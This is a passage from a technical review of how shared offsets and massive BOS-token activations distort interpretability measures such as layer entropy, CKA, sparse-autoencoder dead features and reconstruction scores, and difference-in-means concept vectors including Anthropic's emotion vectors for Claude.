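| Nothing, but the first token has length 1,000 | 0.10 | 4.60 | 0.10 |
| An offset of length 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.60 |

### Correlations and an ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models of 410 million to about 8 billion parameters. They compared how three quantities change from layer to layer: the length of the BOS token's activation, the entropy, and the sink rate (the share of heads with a sink on the BOS token). Changes in length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and of 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. In Pythia models, the changes in all three quantities appeared together early in training, around step 1,000.

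The correlation of −0.9 is partly built in, because the entropy comes from a matrix that includes the BOS token's row. The correlation with the sink rate is weaker but more informative, since attention weights are a separate measurement. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the upper limit from the theorem nearly equals the measured entropy, even with α set to zero, so the length of the BOS token's activation relative to the others is enough to predict the entropy almost exactly. Gemma 7B reaches the same ratio in a different way, with a BOS activation that is long from the start and other activations that shrink.

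The group also intervened in Llama 3 8B, where the first layer's MLP creates the massive activation. They removed only that MLP's output from the BOS token. The length of that token's vector then stayed within about twice that of the other tokens' vectors. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the massive activation builds up over several layers, and they had to remove all of these contributions to eliminate the compression. They also report exceptions in which the sinks remained after the compression was gone.

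The paper gives the entropy values in bits but labels the plotted entropy as normalised, so it is unclear how much spread a value of 0.5 represents. On a scale normalised to 1, it would be half the maximum. If it is 0.5 bits, one direction still holds at least 89% of the total squared length after the intervention, and something other than the BOS token must be causing that concentration.

### Leaving a token out or removing its spike

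The ablation changes the model's computation. Later layers receive a different BOS token, heads lose their sink, and ordinary tokens mix in ways they normally would not. The rise in entropy therefore reflects the loss of a huge row from the matrix and possibly changes in the other rows. To find out whether the other tokens are compressed in the normal model, one has to run it unchanged and leave the first row out of the calculation.

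*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the top direction's share of variance around the mean in the middle layer, with and without the first position. Leaving out that position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%. A constant offset can't explain the Qwen result, because it contributes nothing to variance around the mean. Massive activations on later tokens, such as full stops and line breaks, are a more likely cause.

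Studies may also disagree about the same model because they measure different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B needs hundreds of directions to account for most of its variance at every depth, and that its largest values, in the final layers, are only 30 to 40. This would be compatible with an entropy of 0.02 bits if the study measured only words later in the text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose values reach about 8,000, needs only one or two directions in its middle layers.

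A researcher can also run the model without a BOS token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) did this with a short text and found that the massive activations disappeared in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, but only shrank in Gemma 3. All the Gemma models also predicted text worse without the token, so activations recorded this way may not represent their normal behaviour.

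### Is the compression a stage of computation?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a model into three phases. Roughly the first fifth of the layers mixes information between tokens, the layers from there to about 85% of the depth compress it, and the rest refine the result into a prediction. In the middle phase, attention becomes much more concentrated, mostly on the sink, so tokens exchange less information. Linear probes and 32 tests of text embeddings (tasks such as classification and retrieval) gave their best results at 25 to 75% of the depth, 10 to 20% better than in early or late layers, while next-token prediction kept improving to the end. The researchers argue that compression helps embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail, but that prediction needs that detail restored.

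Another interpretation is that the entropy mostly describes one token, the BOS token. The recovery at the end of the network fits this interpretation too, because the ordinary tokens' vectors grow longer there while the BOS token's vector stops growing or shrinks, which would raise the entropy on its own. The 3% share in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that its ordinary tokens aren't squeezed into one direction, although a measurement at a single layer can't rule out a milder compression that shows only in comparison with other layers.

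The two readings agree that heads attend to the sink in the middle layers, and removing the massive activation stops them from doing so in Llama 3 8B. But the claim that low entropy means the model compresses what it has read lacks support. Good embedding results in the middle layers don't supply it, because many other things could make representations of meaning best about halfway through a network. A more direct test would be to recompute the entropy at every layer without the massive tokens. If the valley were still there, it would reflect the text and not just the BOS token.

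### Centred kernel alignment

Cosines can't compare two different networks, whose coordinates don't correspond and may differ in number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the networks arrange the same inputs instead:

1. Run n inputs through both networks and stack the activations as the rows of X and Y.
2. Subtract from each matrix its own mean row.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between every pair of inputs.
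4. Take the cosine between K and L, treating each table as one long list of numbers.

CKA scores lie between 0 and 1. The measure became popular partly because it could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points when several earlier measures could not, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts.

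Step 2 multiplies each matrix by I − 11ᵀ/n, which *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) calls the centering matrix. It has the same form as the average reference in EEG, but here it removes the mean over inputs. According to *The Confidence Score* (2026), this step was added because an earlier, uncentered version of the score was sensitive to the mean. Because of the centering, adding a fixed vector to all of a network's activations doesn't change CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that rescaling or duplicating some features still does.

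The mean subtraction built into CKA can also produce misleading scores. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA between a layer's input and output to choose which layers to retrain, and treats a low score as a sign of importance. It computes the score from the start token, whose vector is identical in every text before the first layer. Subtracting the mean from that layer's input leaves only zeros, so the first layer scored near zero and looked extremely important. But including it among the retrained layers changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

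Outliers are a more general problem. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write CKA in terms of each network's directions of variance. If one direction dominates in both networks, the score reduces to

CKA ≈ (u · w)²

where u and w are lists, scaled to length 1, of how far each input projects onto the top direction in each network. When a single token is enormous in both, u and w are both close to 1 or −1 for that token and close to 0 for the others, so the score is close to 1 whatever the other tokens do.

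Suppose one network has the 100 activations from the BOS example above. A second network also has a BOS token of length 1,000, but its other 99 tokens lie at two points on a line, 50 at +10 and 49 at −10. The two networks have a CKA of 0.99995, even though the first keeps all the ordinary tokens distinct and the second merges them into two groups. Leaving out the BOS token lowers the CKA to 0.10.

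Nguyen and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers. In large networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical CKA patterns, which earlier work had called block structure. The cause was a small group of images that had very long activations and shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. In all three training runs of one network, the blocks disappeared when the researchers removed the 10% of images with the largest projections, and in one run removing 1% was enough. Another run of the same network responded to white backgrounds instead, so its block looked very different from the one in the first run. Outliers can therefore make layers of one network look alike and make two similarly trained networks look unrelated.

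### Tests on language models

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into both problems. When he averaged the activations of all the tokens in a phrase, even random pairs of phrases had a cosine of about 1, because one early token dominated the average. He then left that token out and compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained copies with random weights. A measure based on each input's nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models (0.18 to 0.30) than for the untrained ones (0.05 to 0.06), which is more plausible.

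He attributes the low score to a few outlier coordinates. This fits the formula, since CKA is near zero when the dominant directions don't match. But he did not test the explanation by removing those coordinates, and outliers may not explain the high score of the untrained models. With few inputs and many coordinates, random activations are almost perpendicular to one another in any network, so K and L are similar and CKA is biased upwards.

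Variation unrelated to the task can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) takes two identical representations and adds strong noise to one. CKA then falls to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original uses and P is the number of inputs. For 4 dimensions and 400 inputs, this is 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains everything in the original.

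The choice between cosine and CKA can reverse a conclusion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared how CodeLlama-7B represents 164 programming problems in different languages. With cosines between averaged activations, Python appeared unusually similar to the other languages, and similarity rose with the length ratio of the two texts (a coefficient of +0.86). With CKA, Python was an outlier, and similarity fell as the length ratio rose (−0.37). The paper treats the CKA result as more reliable, but the comparison changes both the measure and its input, because CKA used the activations of individual tokens and cosine used averages.

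Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) make the broadest comparison, in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They measured how far 21 language models share representations between human languages, and tested whether each measure of sharing predicts how well training on English tasks carries over to other languages. CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73, and its rank correlation with this transfer was 0.14. They explain that the common direction of the cone inflates CKA. CKA subtracts the mean first, so a constant offset can't inflate it, but directions with very high variance can.

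Another of their measures supports this correction. It correlates each coordinate separately between the two languages and averages the results. Like CKA, it subtracts the mean, but it also divides by each coordinate's standard deviation, so a coordinate with a huge variance counts no more than any other. On the same sentence vectors, this measure had a correlation of 0.84 with transfer. This matches what Timkey and van Schijndel found with standardising, but the 0.84 correlation comes mostly from differences between model families and is not significant within them.

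The most misleading measure in the comparison kept only the directions that hold 98% of the variance in the activations. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, that left just two directions, and the measure showed almost complete overlap between the languages. But when Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language, accuracy was at chance using those two directions and 96 to 99% using the discarded ones.

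They recommend publishing two diagnostics with any such score: the average cosine between random activations, and the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance. The two are most useful together. In the example with one huge token, the average cosine is 0 and one direction accounts for 98% of the variance. With a shared offset, the average cosine is 0.99, but reaching 98% of the variance takes 98 directions. OPT-6.7B, with a cosine of 0.99 and 3,477 directions, looks like a model with an offset that subtracting the mean would remove. Qwen3-8B has the same cosine but only two directions, so its activations would still vary mostly along a few directions after the subtraction.

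## Does subtracting the mean change which features a sparse autoencoder finds?

In practice, subtracting the mean before training an SAE can determine whether most of its dictionary works at all. Cosine similarity and CKA are fixed formulas, so we can work out how a shared component affects them. An SAE, however, learns its reference point b together with its dictionary. In principle, b can move to the mean during training, and then subtracting the mean beforehand shouldn't matter.

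The usual symptom is dead features, which are dictionary entries that never activate on any input. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on several networks. Almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. If 70% of a 32,000-entry dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 entries are left to represent concepts.

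### Why features die

When training starts, b is zero and the encoder weights are random, so the constant shift in a feature's input, w·μ, can outweigh the part that depends on the text, w·(x − μ). Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the feature's weight on the large coordinate is 0.01, the shift is +10. The varying part rarely goes beyond ±4, so the feature is active on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the shift is −10 and the feature is never active. Only features with almost no weight on the large coordinate respond to the text.

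Training can't directly repair a silent feature. ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so a small change to the feature's weights doesn't change its output, and the gradient for those weights is zero.

Simon and colleagues mostly study TopK SAEs, which apply ReLU and then keep only the k largest feature activations for each token. In these SAEs, a feature can also die when its input is positive, because features that point along the mean always fill the k places.

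### Predicting the death rate

Simon and colleagues show that the death rate before training depends on one number, the ratio of the mean's length to the size of the variation around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The derivation has four steps:

1. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector of length L is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation L/√d in d dimensions.
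2. Across features, the shift therefore has standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. Across tokens, a feature's varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.
3. The largest of 100,000 samples from a normal distribution is typically about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. A feature whose shift is below −4.26‖σ‖/√d will probably stay negative on all of them.
4. The share of features with such a shift is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

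The dimension d cancels, so the same formula applies to small and large networks. In a TopK SAE with n features, the activation threshold is above zero. When γ is large, the same k features are selected on nearly every token, so a feature must reach the level that only k of the n shifts exceed. The share of dead features is then about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42.

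Random weights are equally likely to point along the mean or against it, so under ReLU as many features are always active as are never active.

| γ | Never active (ReLU) | Always active (ReLU) | Dead with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | about 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 99.2% |

At γ = 15, only about 22% of ReLU features respond to the input. The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3, so the 3% in the first row is approximate.

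### Tests on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of dead features in untrained SAEs across 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that ReLU sets to zero and 0.89 for features that TopK never selects. These results strongly support a formula with no parameters fitted to the data, but they don't show how many features stay dead after training.

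The result also depends on how one measures γ. The researchers rescaled each token's activation with LayerNorm before computing γ, because a few very long vectors inflate σ and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, γ computed from raw activations had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the death rate, the opposite of the expected relationship.

Some layers have fewer dead features than the formula predicts. In one ESM3 layer, the varying part of a typical feature's input reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate features that the formula counts as dead.

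### What centering improves

Simon and colleagues centre the activations by starting b at the centre of the data instead of at zero. In a middle layer of ESM3, where γ is about 8, this reduced the share of dead features before training from 83% to nearly zero. In AlphaFold3, the share fell from 98% to under 5%. After training without centring, about 75% of the ESM3 features were dead, or about 25% with an additional training loss designed to revive them. With centring, the share stayed near zero.

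To test whether the extra features are useful, the researchers counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one ESM3 feature detected well. Detecting a concept well meant an F1 score above 0.7, which requires few misses and few false alarms.

| Dictionary size | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

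A centred dictionary finds more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Much of this difference could be because the centred dictionary has more live features. In another ESM3 experiment, only about 1,400 of 8,192 uncentred features were alive, so a centred dictionary with 2,048 features may have more live ones.

A second test used a separate model to score the similarity of the inputs that most activate each feature. With centering, about 5,000 ESM3 features scored above zero, compared with about 1,500 without it. The number scoring above 0.5 only about doubled, so high scorers made up a smaller share of the features above zero. These results favour centering because it produced more coherent features, but they don't show that the typical feature scoring above zero is better.

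Language models benefit much less from centering. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their study, and centering barely changed the results for GPT-2 and Pythia. None of these models has more than about 410 million parameters, so the study doesn't show how often larger ones need centering.

Centering also failed on Evo1, a DNA model. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions hold 99% of the variance around the mean. TopK nearly always selects the features that happen to line up with these directions, and 73% of features were still dead before training. Rescaling all directions to equal variance removed the problem, but it also makes errors in low-variance directions count as much as errors in high-variance ones.

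### The mean can be the wrong centre

The "mean-centering" in these experiments usually isn't subtraction of the ordinary mean. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. A few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean a long way, but they hardly affect the median. The two agree closely in 15 of the 19 models. In the other four, the choice matters a great deal, as the share of dead features before training shows:

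| Model | No centering | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, subtracting the mean is worse than not subtracting it, because it gives the ordinary tokens an offset they didn't have.

Practice varies. According to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic started b at the mean in its early SAEs but not in its later ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses a geometric median for b in an SAE for Qwen3-8B. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds the mean and standard deviation into the SAE's weights after training, as the developers of Gemma Scope did.

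### Different content or better training?

If training could move b to the centre without help, subtracting the mean first would only save time. Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could set γ directly and knew the true features.

At γ = 20, features that TopK had excluded became active again within about 200,000 training steps, even with b fixed. The activations of the selected features gradually shrank, which let others into the top k. Features that ReLU had set to zero recovered much more slowly, and only when b could change. This makes sense because all features share b, so the active features can move it towards the mean, which raises the inputs of the inactive ones.

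The larger the offset, the longer b takes to reach the mean. At γ of 5 or less, b reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had reached about 90% at γ = 20 and only 50 to 70% at γ of 30 or more. The live features learn the mean faster than b does because their weights multiply the large input, so a small change in a weight has a big effect. Once they reconstruct the mean, little error remains to push b towards it. When the researchers froze all the weights and trained only b, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps at γ = 20.

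In real networks b can move even more slowly, because the distance it has to cover depends on the mean's absolute length. After 100,000 steps it had covered less than 0.3% of that distance in AlphaFold3, a layer of ESM3 and a layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5. AlphaFold3 and another ESM3 layer both had a γ of about 15 and began with about 98% dead features, but the mean's length was about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of the features were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in the ESM3 layer.

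Centering mostly fixes a training problem. The activations carry the same information before and after the subtraction, but an uncentered SAE may never learn to use it. The features it does find can also differ, since some of them help reconstruct the offset. Centering helped the SAE recover the true features in the artificial data, where the average cosine between each one and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

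We still don't know whether the two kinds of SAE would find the same features if the uncentred one trained long enough. To find out, someone would have to train both from the same random weights until the uncentred SAE's b had converged, then match their features one by one. Simon and colleagues compare death rates, concept counts and coherence scores instead.

The comparison would also need a baseline, because SAEs differ even with the same reference point. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained TopK SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, and counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Only 47 to 66% of features were shared, depending on the model. So if SAEs trained with and without centring shared half their features, that alone wouldn't show that centring had changed anything.

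### After centering, one direction can still dominate

In that comparison, the mean was subtracted from the SAEs' inputs, yet in the middle layers of the ten language models, 70 to 99.9% of the remaining variance lay along one direction. The paper attributes this to massive activations.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. It can rebuild the activation (600, 0) from one feature along (1, 0) with strength 600. It can also use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 500, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions are exact, and TopK doesn't penalise large strengths, so SAEs trained with different seeds settle on different sets of features. If a researcher switches off one feature of the pair, the remaining one produces (300, −400), which includes a large error in an unrelated direction. The switched-off feature therefore looks very important,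 even though another training run might not find it.

The paper ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened when each was set to zero, and checked how many of the top 50 also appeared under another seed. It then tried two corrections. One keeps the SAE unchanged but drops features from the ranking if they are partly aligned with the dominant direction. The other removes the direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output.

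| Model | All features shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

Excluding a few features from the ranking works about as well as retraining, so the original dictionaries already contained the reproducible features. The dominant direction mostly affected which ones a researcher would notice. Removing it changed the average accuracy of classifiers built on 20 features by less than one percentage point across four text tasks, which supports this interpretation.

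This happens partly because TopK does not penalise strength. In the example, the pair uses a total strength of 1,000 and the single feature uses 600, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and hardly changed the reconstruction error.

### Leaving out the BOS token

Another option is to keep extreme tokens out of the SAE's training data. The public collections that omit start and end tokens do this. Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, instead removed activations with extreme lengths, but doesn't state the cutoff.

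Tokens with massive activations take up a lot of the dictionary's capacity. On these tokens, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active features to reconstruct the dominant direction. The Llama-3.1-8B SAEs had 62 features for this purpose that were active almost only on the BOS token, and just 3% of them reappeared under another seed. Leaving out the BOS token should free those features for ordinary text.

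Excluding the first position isn't enough for Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction still dominates. Filtering activations by vector length works better for such models because it also catches extreme tokens later in the text. With either method, the SAE never learns to reconstruct the excluded tokens. A researcher who replaces a model's activations with the SAE's output should keep the original activations for those tokens, or the experiment will partly measure the SAE's failure on them.

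### Features that are active on most tokens

Researchers want SAE features to be active rarely, so that each can have a specific meaning. But many SAEs contain dense features, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines as features active on more than 10% of tokens.

If b doesn't absorb the mean offset, the SAE learns dense features, because features that point along the mean are always active. A quantity that varies on every token can also produce dense features, and their number then depends on b. Suppose a model tracks a quantity along a direction d, with values from −5 to 5. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so if b is at 0 along d, the SAE needs two opposite features, d and −d, each active on about half the tokens. If b is at −5, a single feature with strengths from 0 to 10 can represent the same values, and it is active on almost every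 token.

Pairs of opposite features are common in practice. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, most features active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also found such pairs in SAEs for GPT-2 and suggested that the pairs were a training failure in which one feature cancels the other's unwanted activity.

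Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense features are only a product of training. They removed every direction that the dense features span from Gemma's layer 25 activations, then trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense features than the original. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features reappeared. So the cause must lie in the activations. But the removal deletes both the offset and the variation along those directions, so the test doesn't show which of the two the dense features represented.

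Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of the text, sentence or paragraph, which a constant offset could not do. Others track the model's uncertainty about the next token, and removing one of these directions changed that uncertainty. One pair mostly reconstructs the direction of greatest variance and has no obvious meaning. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so the paper's title is too strong as a general claim. Still, deleting every dense feature as an artefact would discard information that the model uses.

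### Reconstruction scores measured from zero

A shared offset also makes an SAE look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher scores it by the fraction of the activations' squared length that it reproduces:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x‖²)

An SAE that ignored its input and always returned μ would have an average squared error of ‖σ‖². The average squared length is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so its score would be

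‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²)

The useless SAE scores 50% at γ = 1, 98.5% at γ = 8 and 99.6% at γ = 15. It scores 0% when the score is measured from the mean.

Scores based on the language model's predictions have a similar problem, because an SAE can get a high score just by avoiding a very bad baseline. On the scale that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, 0% is the prediction loss with every activation set to zero, and 100% is the normal loss, which is 2.54 for Gemma-7B (lower is better). Setting the activations to zero after the last layer gives a loss of 12.45, the same as guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. Earlier in the network, setting them to zero is worse than uniform guessing, with a loss of 16.15 at layer 6 and 30.36 at layer 13.

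The baseline can even reverse a comparison. The table shows two of their SAEs, with a second score that uses uniform guessing as 0%.

| SAE | Loss with the SAE | Loss with zeros | Score from zero | Score from uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 3.44 | 30.36 | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| Layer 20 | 3.27 | 19.59 | 95.7% | 92.7% |

The layer 13 SAE worsens the predictions more, but it scores higher because replacing activations with zeros worsens them so much more at that layer. Replacing every activation with the mean would be a better baseline, since it keeps the offset and removes only what varies. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention one attention layer where mean replacement lowered the loss, because their text differed from Gemma's training data.

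Measuring from the mean removes the offset's contribution to a reconstruction score, but not that of a dominant direction. If the direction holds a fraction p of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance is 1 − p times the unexplained share of the remaining variance. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

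The same paper checked public SAEs for this gap. For Qwen Scope, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall unexplained share. The two shares were almost equal after removing activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. Those activations were only about 0.8% of the total in the early and middle layers tested. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 after the centering and rescaling that those SAEs apply to each token.

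## How does the comparison set shape a concept vector?

Researchers who already have a concept in mind usually look for it with a difference-in-means vector instead of a sparse autoencoder. Like the direction in the sleeper-agent detector, this vector is the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on a comparison set. Shifting every activation by the same amount doesn't change the vector, but changing the comparison set can make two nearly identical vectors point in opposite directions.

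### Why subtract anything?

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe an activation on an example of a concept as

x = αf + b + v

An example's activation can be written as αf + b + v, where f is the concept's direction, α is how strongly the example shows the concept, b is an offset that all activations share, and v is what is particular to the example. Averaging over many examples cancels v, if it varies randomly, and leaves αf + b. Subtracting the average over a sample of ordinary training text, which is roughly b, then leaves approximately αf.

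Without the subtraction, the offset hides the concept. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and listed the tokens that each average promoted most. All three lists were the same: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the subtraction, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

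The subtraction can also improve steering. The researchers added vectors to GPT-J's activations to make it perform tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, the subtraction raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through gains on capitals and English-to-French translation. It didn't help at some layers, and the strength of the offset didn't predict which ones.

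Ordinary text contains some fantasy, so subtracting its average removes some of the fantasy component along with the offset. The examples may also differ from ordinary text in ways unrelated to the concept. In one experiment, the examples were "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5, so the vector may partly represent GPT-3.5's style.

### The same concepts from four reference points

Suppose there are K concepts, and the average activation for concept i is b + eᵢ. The offset b has length 10. Each eᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to b and to the other e's, so the concepts are unrelated. The dot product of any two averages is 100, and each average has a squared length of 101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99.

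Now subtract the mean of all K averages. The vectors that remain have equal lengths, so by Abrahao's identity their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1). All the pairs are alike in this example, so each pair has exactly that cosine. Two other comparison sets give different results again:

| Vector subtracted | 2 concepts | 3 concepts | 171 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
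| The offset b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mean of the K concepts | −1 | −0.5 | −0.006 |
| The average for one further concept, b + n | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With only two concepts, subtracting their mean from each makes their vectors exact opposites, whether the concepts are "happy" and "sad" or "happy" and "Tuesday". In the last row, n is another perpendicular vector of length 1. Every concept vector in that row contains −n, so they all look related.

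Speech models show the effect in the first row. *The False Resonance* (2026) found cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.98 for random pairs of recordings, using embeddings from a model that recognises emotion in speech. It therefore subtracts the mean embedding of the dataset under test. This spreads the scores out, but the same two recordings can now score differently in different datasets.

Shared examples can also make concept vectors look alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions for a speech model from ten speakers, then rebuilt them from separate halves of the group. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from the shared voices. When the speakers were separate, two "angry" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had one of 0.60, so the two emotions were hardly distinguishable.

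### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The most prominent recent use of concept vectors is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer, Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions told it to convey the emotion without naming it.
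2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all stories for the same emotion.
3. From each emotion's average they subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions.
4. They took the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions of greatest variation that together explain half the variance, and projected these out of the emotion vectors.

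They then scored new text by projecting its activations onto the vectors. Write mₑ for the average of emotion e and m̄ for the mean over all 171. Leaving out step 4, the score of an activation x is

(mₑ − m̄)·x = mₑ·x − m̄·x

The last term is the average of x's dot products with all 171 emotion averages. Step 3 therefore works like the average reference in EEG, with emotions in place of electrodes: it subtracts a number that is the same for every emotion but changes from token to token. The 171 scores sum to zero on every token, and they don't change if x's dot products with all the emotion averages rise by the same amount. Step 4 doesn't alter this. When the researchers report cosines instead, the cosines sum to zero after each is multiplied by the length of its emotion's vector.

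### What a negative score means

A negative score for "happy" means the activation has a smaller dot product with the happy average than with the mean of the 171 emotion averages. This doesn't imply that happiness is absent or that the text is sad.

Suppose, for example, that neutral text has the activation b, happiness adds h and sadness adds s, where b, h and s are mutually perpendicular and h and s have length 1. Subtracting the mean activation of happy and sad text from the activation of happy text gives the happy vector (h − s)/2. Subtracting the activation of neutral text instead gives h.

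| Text | Activation | Score from the mean of happy and sad | Score from neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | b | 0 | 0 |
| Happy | b + h | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sad | b + s | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bittersweet | b + h + s | 0 | 1 |

When happiness is measured from the mean, bittersweet text gets the same happiness score as neutral text. Sad text contains as much happiness as neutral text, and its score is negative only because it also contains sadness.

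Real scores fit this reading. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, its score in Claude's late layers dropped to about zero, not below. In another transcript, the "loving" vector had negative scores on most of a businesslike reply. Those scores mean only that "loving" fits the reply less well than the average emotion does, not that the reply is unloving. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes blue highlights in such transcripts as decreased activation but doesn't specify the baseline. In some of the blackmail results, zero is instead the average over more than 6,000 transcripts.

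The average emotion isn't neutral either. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and labelled 68 of 171 emotions positive and 103 negative. If positive emotions scored +1 for pleasantness, negative ones −1 and neutral text 0, the average emotion would score about −0.2. Neutral text would then seem slightly pleasant relative to that average.

### Which findings depend on the subtraction?

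Subtracting m̄·x lowers all 171 scores on a token by the same amount, so it doesn't change which emotion scores highest on that token. But m̄·x differs between texts, so subtracting it can change whether an emotion's score rises or falls from one text to the next. Similarly, changing the reference in EEG alters the waveform at an electrode but not the shape of the scalp map at one instant.

Subtracting the mean beforehand doesn't change the main axes of the emotion space, because principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding them, subtracts it anyway. In Claude, the first axis explains 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are. The second explains 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity.

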